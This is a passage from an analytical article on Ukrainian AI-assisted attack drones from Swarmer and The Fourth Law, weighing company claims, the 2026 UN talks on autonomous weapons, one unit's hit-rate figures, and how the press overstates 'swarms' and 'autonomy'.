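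Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the requirement for a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators face constant pressure to defer to a machine that works faster than they do, so their approval means little. Azhnyuk answers that a tool can serve good or bad ends and "it's the human that decides how to use that tool". He compares his company's drones to calculators and says they are no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of artillery shells.

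Azhnyuk's argument is more convincing for TFL-1, because the pilot finds the target without a suggestion from the software and so has no machine judgement to defer to. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell either, although a shell cannot mistake one vehicle for another and follow the wrong one. Hoskins's objection is stronger against software that proposes targets, as the interceptor module does, and stronger still if Swarmer's drones select targets inside an area. Knowing that the machines will not rebel does not address the worry that a person will approve a bad target because the software suggested it.

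Azhnyuk also argues that Ukraine needs AI because it gives the country an advantage against an enemy with far greater resources. Hoskins partly agrees, saying that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told UNITED24 Media that there is an obvious need for clarity. Necessity explains why Ukraine wants such weapons, but commanders and software companies cannot use it to determine which uses are lawful.

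President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has both defended these weapons and called for limits on them. According to the United Nations, he told the General Assembly in 2025 that Ukraine had built its attack drones out of necessity, and that rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. ZN.UA's *Зеленський: мир потрібен до того, як ШІ почне сам вирішувати долю війни* (2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 he warned of a real probability that AI, and not only people, would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield in 2027. He called for the world to slow the development of lethal weapons and for peace before then.

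His government meanwhile pays companies to develop autonomous drones and swarms. The two positions are consistent if Ukraine wants limits but will accept them only when they also bind Russia, but its restraint then depends on an international agreement.

### The UN talks in 2026

States have been discussing such an agreement in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) explains that the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a text that nearly all the others support.

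Before the treaty's review conference in November, support for controls looked broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, proposed negotiations to complete a draft treaty protocol by 2028, and that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November the ICRC, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

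The conference ended early on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. Russia refused to allow the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but its legal status is undecided. They have two years to suggest regulations, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

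Negotiators told NPR that this was better than nothing and that it showed the UN's disarmament process could still function. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, objected that armies are already using the technology and that delay puts civilians at risk. Because the new instrument also needs consensus, Russia can block it again. Until states agree on one, the only limits written specifically for autonomous strikes by Ukrainian drones are those of the defence ministry, which can change them.

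## Evidence of battlefield use

Ukrainian units use both companies' products in combat. The frequency of use and the number of extra hits that result are harder to establish, because most published figures come from the companies or from speakers at their events.

### Swarmer's 100,000 missions

Swarmer says its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine. The count includes flights "at varying degrees of autonomy", so it does not measure how many attacks involved drones working as a group.

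A rough calculation suggests that most did not. An officer told the Wall Street Journal (2025) that his unit had used Swarmer's technology more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. A hundred such operations make 300 flights, so reaching 100,000 would take more than 300 equally active units, or more than 100 units that each flew three times as much.

Swarmer also gives different starting dates. Its June 2026 prospectus dates the first combat use to 2023, while a press release published that month by its data partner, Molfar Intelligence (2026), counts missions since April 2024. The Journal reports that Ukrainian forces first used the technology around autumn 2024, to lay mines. These dates are compatible if front-line trials began in 2023, counting began the next spring and coordinated missions followed months later. Swarmer does not appear to have explained the difference.

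The reported total has also not changed. In March, DroneXL (2026) gave it as more than 100,000 flights, and Swarmer used the same wording in its November results. Reaching 100,000 by March would have taken about 140 flights a day since April 2024, and at that pace the company would have added over 30,000 more by November. Swarmer may have kept the old wording while flights continued at that pace, but "more than 100,000" would also be true if use had fallen sharply.

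According to MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, Swarmer's managers say that slow defence procurement makes revenue uneven and that they are watching deployments. Deployments therefore matter to investors too, and outsiders could track them if there were a monthly count, split by the number of drones in each group and by level of autonomy.

### The Fourth Law's claims and the cost of a hit

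The Fourth Law says TFL-1 makes missions two to four times as likely to succeed and adds about 10 per cent to the cost of a drone, as Stanislavova reported in December 2026. She also reported that more than 70 Ukrainian units use the company's guidance systems in combat.

In *One pilot, five bombers*, an August article in Euromaidan Press (Mukhina, 2026), Maksym Savanevskyi gives the same multiple, saying that automatic target lock makes a cheap radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. According to LB.ua, he is The Fourth Law's communications director, so his statement is not independent confirmation of the company's claim.

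To see what the claim would mean for an army's budget, suppose an ordinary FPV drone costs $500 and one in five hits its target. Both numbers are assumptions. The cost per hit is the drone's price divided by its hit rate.

| | Price per drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | $500 | 20% | 5 | $2,500 |
| With the module, success doubled | $550 | 40% | 2.5 | $1,375 |
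| With the module, success quadrupled | $550 | 80% | 1.25 | $688 |

The percentage saving does not depend on the assumed price. If the module adds a tenth to the cost, doubling the hit rate cuts the cost per hit by 45 per cent, and quadrupling it does so by about 72 per cent. The module lowers the cost per hit if it raises hits by more than a tenth, so it could be a good purchase even if The Fourth Law greatly exaggerates its effect.

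The improvement depends more on the starting hit rate. A rate above 25 per cent cannot quadruple, and one above 50 per cent cannot double. A fourfold improvement is therefore possible only for crews that miss at least three times out of four, perhaps because they are inexperienced or face heavy jamming. A strong crew on a quiet stretch of front would gain much less.

The Fourth Law has not published the information that would replace these assumptions, including the module's price, customers' hit rates before they bought it, and the conditions under which the company measured the improvement. It is also unclear whether "mission success" means hitting the target, disabling it or only reaching it.

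More autonomy than TFL-1 offers would cost much more. Andrii Chulyk, who runs the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, estimated in Mukhina's article that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a pilot-flown night FPV drone with automatic lock. The $700 drone would need to hit 35 per cent of the time to match the cost per hit of a $2,000 drone that never missed.

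The more expensive drone therefore has to save pilots or reach targets that cheaper ones cannot. Sine Engineering, which sells autonomy modules and so has an interest in the comparison, argues that one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones in difficult missions.

### What journalists saw

In October 2026, NPR's Joanna Kakissis visited a field outside Kyiv where The Fourth Law was testing its drones. She watched a pilot select an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The drone, which carried no explosive, locked onto the car and flew itself to it.

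Kakissis therefore saw TFL-1 perform its central function on a moving target, with a location and driver provided by the company. NPR's account mentions no jamming during the flight, no smoke and no attempt by the driver to escape. The head of the test team told her that AI drones are hard to jam, but the test she describes did not show this. NPR also reports, without giving a source, that dozens of military units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. That is compatible with the figure of more than 70 units, which covers all of the company's guidance systems.

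The Wall Street Journal's September 2025 report, which the technology site Slashdot quoted at length, opens with three Ukrainian drones flying to a Russian position in darkness and deciding among themselves when to strike. The Journal attributes its account of swarm use to a senior Ukrainian officer and to Swarmer, although the opening reads like an eyewitness scene. The officer said that other units had flown as many as eight drones together. Serhii Kupriienko, then Swarmer's chief executive, said the company had tested the software with up to 25, and Mezha reported that Swarmer was preparing a test with 100.

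These numbers are not equally reliable. The officer knew his own unit's operations at first hand, and a unit is unlikely to use software more than a hundred times if it is useless. His figure of eight drones came from what he knew of others' operations. The figure of 25 comes from the vendor and refers to tests, and 100 was only a plan. The number of uses also doesn't show how many of the bombs hit anything.

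Combat video offers a closer view of the front. In July 2025, The Fourth Law gave the Kyiv Independent footage of what the newspaper called particularly effective last-mile targeting. Such clips show that the system can hit a real target but not how often it misses, because companies choose what to release and have little reason to publish their failures.

The same article reported Yaroslav Azhnyuk's forecast that his drones could work on their own by the end of 2025. Ten months after that date, NPR watched a pilot fly one to its target area. In August 2026, Savanevskyi predicted that Ukrainian manufacturers would field automatic systems for destroying Shahed-type drones by the end of the year.

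According to a report on the war's AI weapons, reposted under the title *Ukranian Drones*, drones under full human control remain far more common than partly autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds. No publicly known drone in the war automates every step of a mission. The report also describes a Ukrainian company, X-Drone, that trained software to find a stationary target such as an oil tank and hit it without a pilot. X-Drone's founder spoke to the reporters on condition of anonymity.

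### One unit's hit rate

The most detailed combat figures for TFL-1 come from Major Maksym Gromov. His unit launched 608 Lupynis drones in five months and hit 436 targets, according to Smith (2026) in *Ukraine’s autonomous weapons makers push for industrial scale*. That is a hit rate of about 72 per cent. Of those hits, 284 were on moving vehicles and people. Gromov also said the depth his unit could cover had grown from three to ten kilometres.

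He presented these results in early 2026 at a closed-door event that The Fourth Law and Odd Systems organised for officials, soldiers and investors. The numbers could still be accurate despite that setting, and they are more useful than a selection of successful strikes because they include the 172 drones that missed. With so many launches, luck alone would move the rate by only a few percentage points.

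Smith's article gives no hit rate for drones without the module. If TFL-1 doubled or quadrupled the unit's success rate, the unit's ordinary drones would have hit between 18 and 36 per cent of the time. Gromov's launch records could probably confirm or refute this.

Even two such rates would be hard to compare. A commander may give the new drones to the best pilots, which would make the module look better than it is, or save them for the most heavily jammed sectors, which would make it look worse. Parked trucks are easier to hit than moving ones, and fog makes both harder to see. Neither Gromov's count nor the company's multiple appears to control for pilot, target, weather or jamming. A fair trial would use the same pilots for both types of drone, randomly assign the type before each launch, and record every result.

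The airframe could also matter. Ukrainian developers make standalone software for many different platforms, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The Fourth Law designed Lupynis around its own module, and another manufacturer's drone may perform better or worse with that module.

LB.ua reports that in March 2026 members of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using a comparable product, the Bumblebee drone from Swift Beat, a company of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. These drones recognise a target, lock on to it and carry through the attack, even under jamming. The soldiers' account makes it more credible that terminal guidance helps in combat, but it does not show how The Fourth Law's version compares.

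### Five bombers and one pilot

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, now uses route-planning software that lets one pilot handle up to five bombers, according to Mukhina, who summarises reporting by the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka. The pilot connects to each drone for a few minutes to line up its strike. Without the software, a large raid would normally occupy one pilot per drone for the whole trip. Targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch point, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way.

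Five separate pilots would spend a total of more than four hours flying there and back. If the bombers arrive one after another and each strike takes five minutes, one pilot could make all five strikes in under half an hour.

Mukhina's article does not name the software's maker or connect the system to Swarmer or The Fourth Law. The system divides work in a similar way to the defence ministry's multi-drone control, but that does not establish who supplied it. Lasar's Group's use of the system is therefore good evidence that Ukrainian units want one pilot to run several drones, but it cannot count as a success for either company.

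The unit needs fewer pilots because it automates the bombers' journey, which is simpler than coordinating an attack. The article does not describe the bombers sharing information or dividing tasks, as drones in a swarm would.

### Doubts from soldiers and analysts

Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, which specialises in unmanned systems, expects interceptors to move towards "fire and forget" operation. But he warned in the same article against autonomy for its own sake. He said that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more people. Since saving personnel is the main argument for such systems, a fair assessment has to count technicians as well as pilots.

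Ground vehicles have their own limits, which matter to Swarmer because it plans to buy Ratel Robotics. Oleh Fedoryshyn of the robot maker DevDroid said that front-line tracks are cratered and unmarked. His company's machines drive themselves only across short stretches without a radio link, and then the operator takes over again.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, covers both armies. Like the evidence on TFL-1, its evidence on Russia is weak because the performance claims come from the sellers. Russian developers said that their Tyuvik attack drone could strike without a pilot's help once an operator had chosen the target, and announced in May 2025 that serial production had begun.

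More than a year later, Artem Veselov reached a similar conclusion in Militarnyi, writing that neither Ukraine nor Russia had managed real swarm coordination at scale. He considers coordinating three, eight or 25 drones a real technical achievement, but far from running hundreds across a large area.

Swarmer gave a cautious outlook in a spring 2026 interview with the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The company's stated goal was to replace all drone operators. Kryzhanivska (2026) drew on that interview and several others in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, and found clear progress but nobody willing to predict when collaborative autonomy would fully arrive.

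### How the press uses "swarm" and "autonomous"

The Journal reported in its headline that AI-powered drone swarms had entered the battlefield, and the typical operation it described involved three drones. Six months later, other Western journalists were still describing swarms as a future technology. A CBS *60 Minutes Overtime* report, which Small Wars Journal summarised in March 2026, presented them as the next big breakthrough. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), published the same month, notes that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. Its opening picture shows The Fourth Law's Zerov-8, an interceptor that a pilot flies individually.

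"Autonomous" is used just as loosely. Both NPR and Smith call Lupynis an autonomous drone, although its software steers only the last few hundred metres. NPR explains this clearly, but a reader who sees only Smith's opening line, about 608 autonomous drones launched against Russian forces, could easily imagine drones that find and attack targets on their own.

Other outlets changed the meaning of the Journal's story further when they retold it. In the original, an operator set the search zone and gave the command to engage, but Daily Caller News Foundation's *AI Drone ‘Swarms’ Unleashed On Ukraine Battlefields, Marking New Era Of Warfare* says the drones chose where to strike "without human input". SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* says one operator can now direct many drones, but the officer's missions also needed a planner and a navigator.

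Some later coverage also made the sourcing sound stronger. The Journal relied on one officer and the company, but DroneXL (2025) wrote that "Ukrainian officials confirm" the deployment. Firstpost was more careful and reported Robert Tollast's reservation about calling this a full swarm. The combat details in all these reports come from that one officer and the company, so the repeated coverage is not broad confirmation.

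Company figures spread in much the same way. The passages below concern the main claims about use and performance.

| Article | Claim | Source named for it |
|---|---|---|
| DroneXL, March 2026 | Swarmer's software has run more than 100,000 combat missions | None |
| MarketBeat | The same figure | Swarmer |
| Stanislavova | TFL-1 raises mission success two to four times | The Fourth Law |
| Stanislavova | More than 70 units use its guidance systems | None |
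| NPR | Dozens of units use Lupynis | None |
| Smith | 436 hits from 608 launches | Major Gromov, at the companies' event |

None of the six passages cites a second source, and three cite no source at all. Some of these gaps are hard to avoid in wartime, when armies keep strike records secret and reporters can rarely follow a drone to its target. Journalists can still name the source of a figure, as MarketBeat did when it attributed the mission count to Swarmer.
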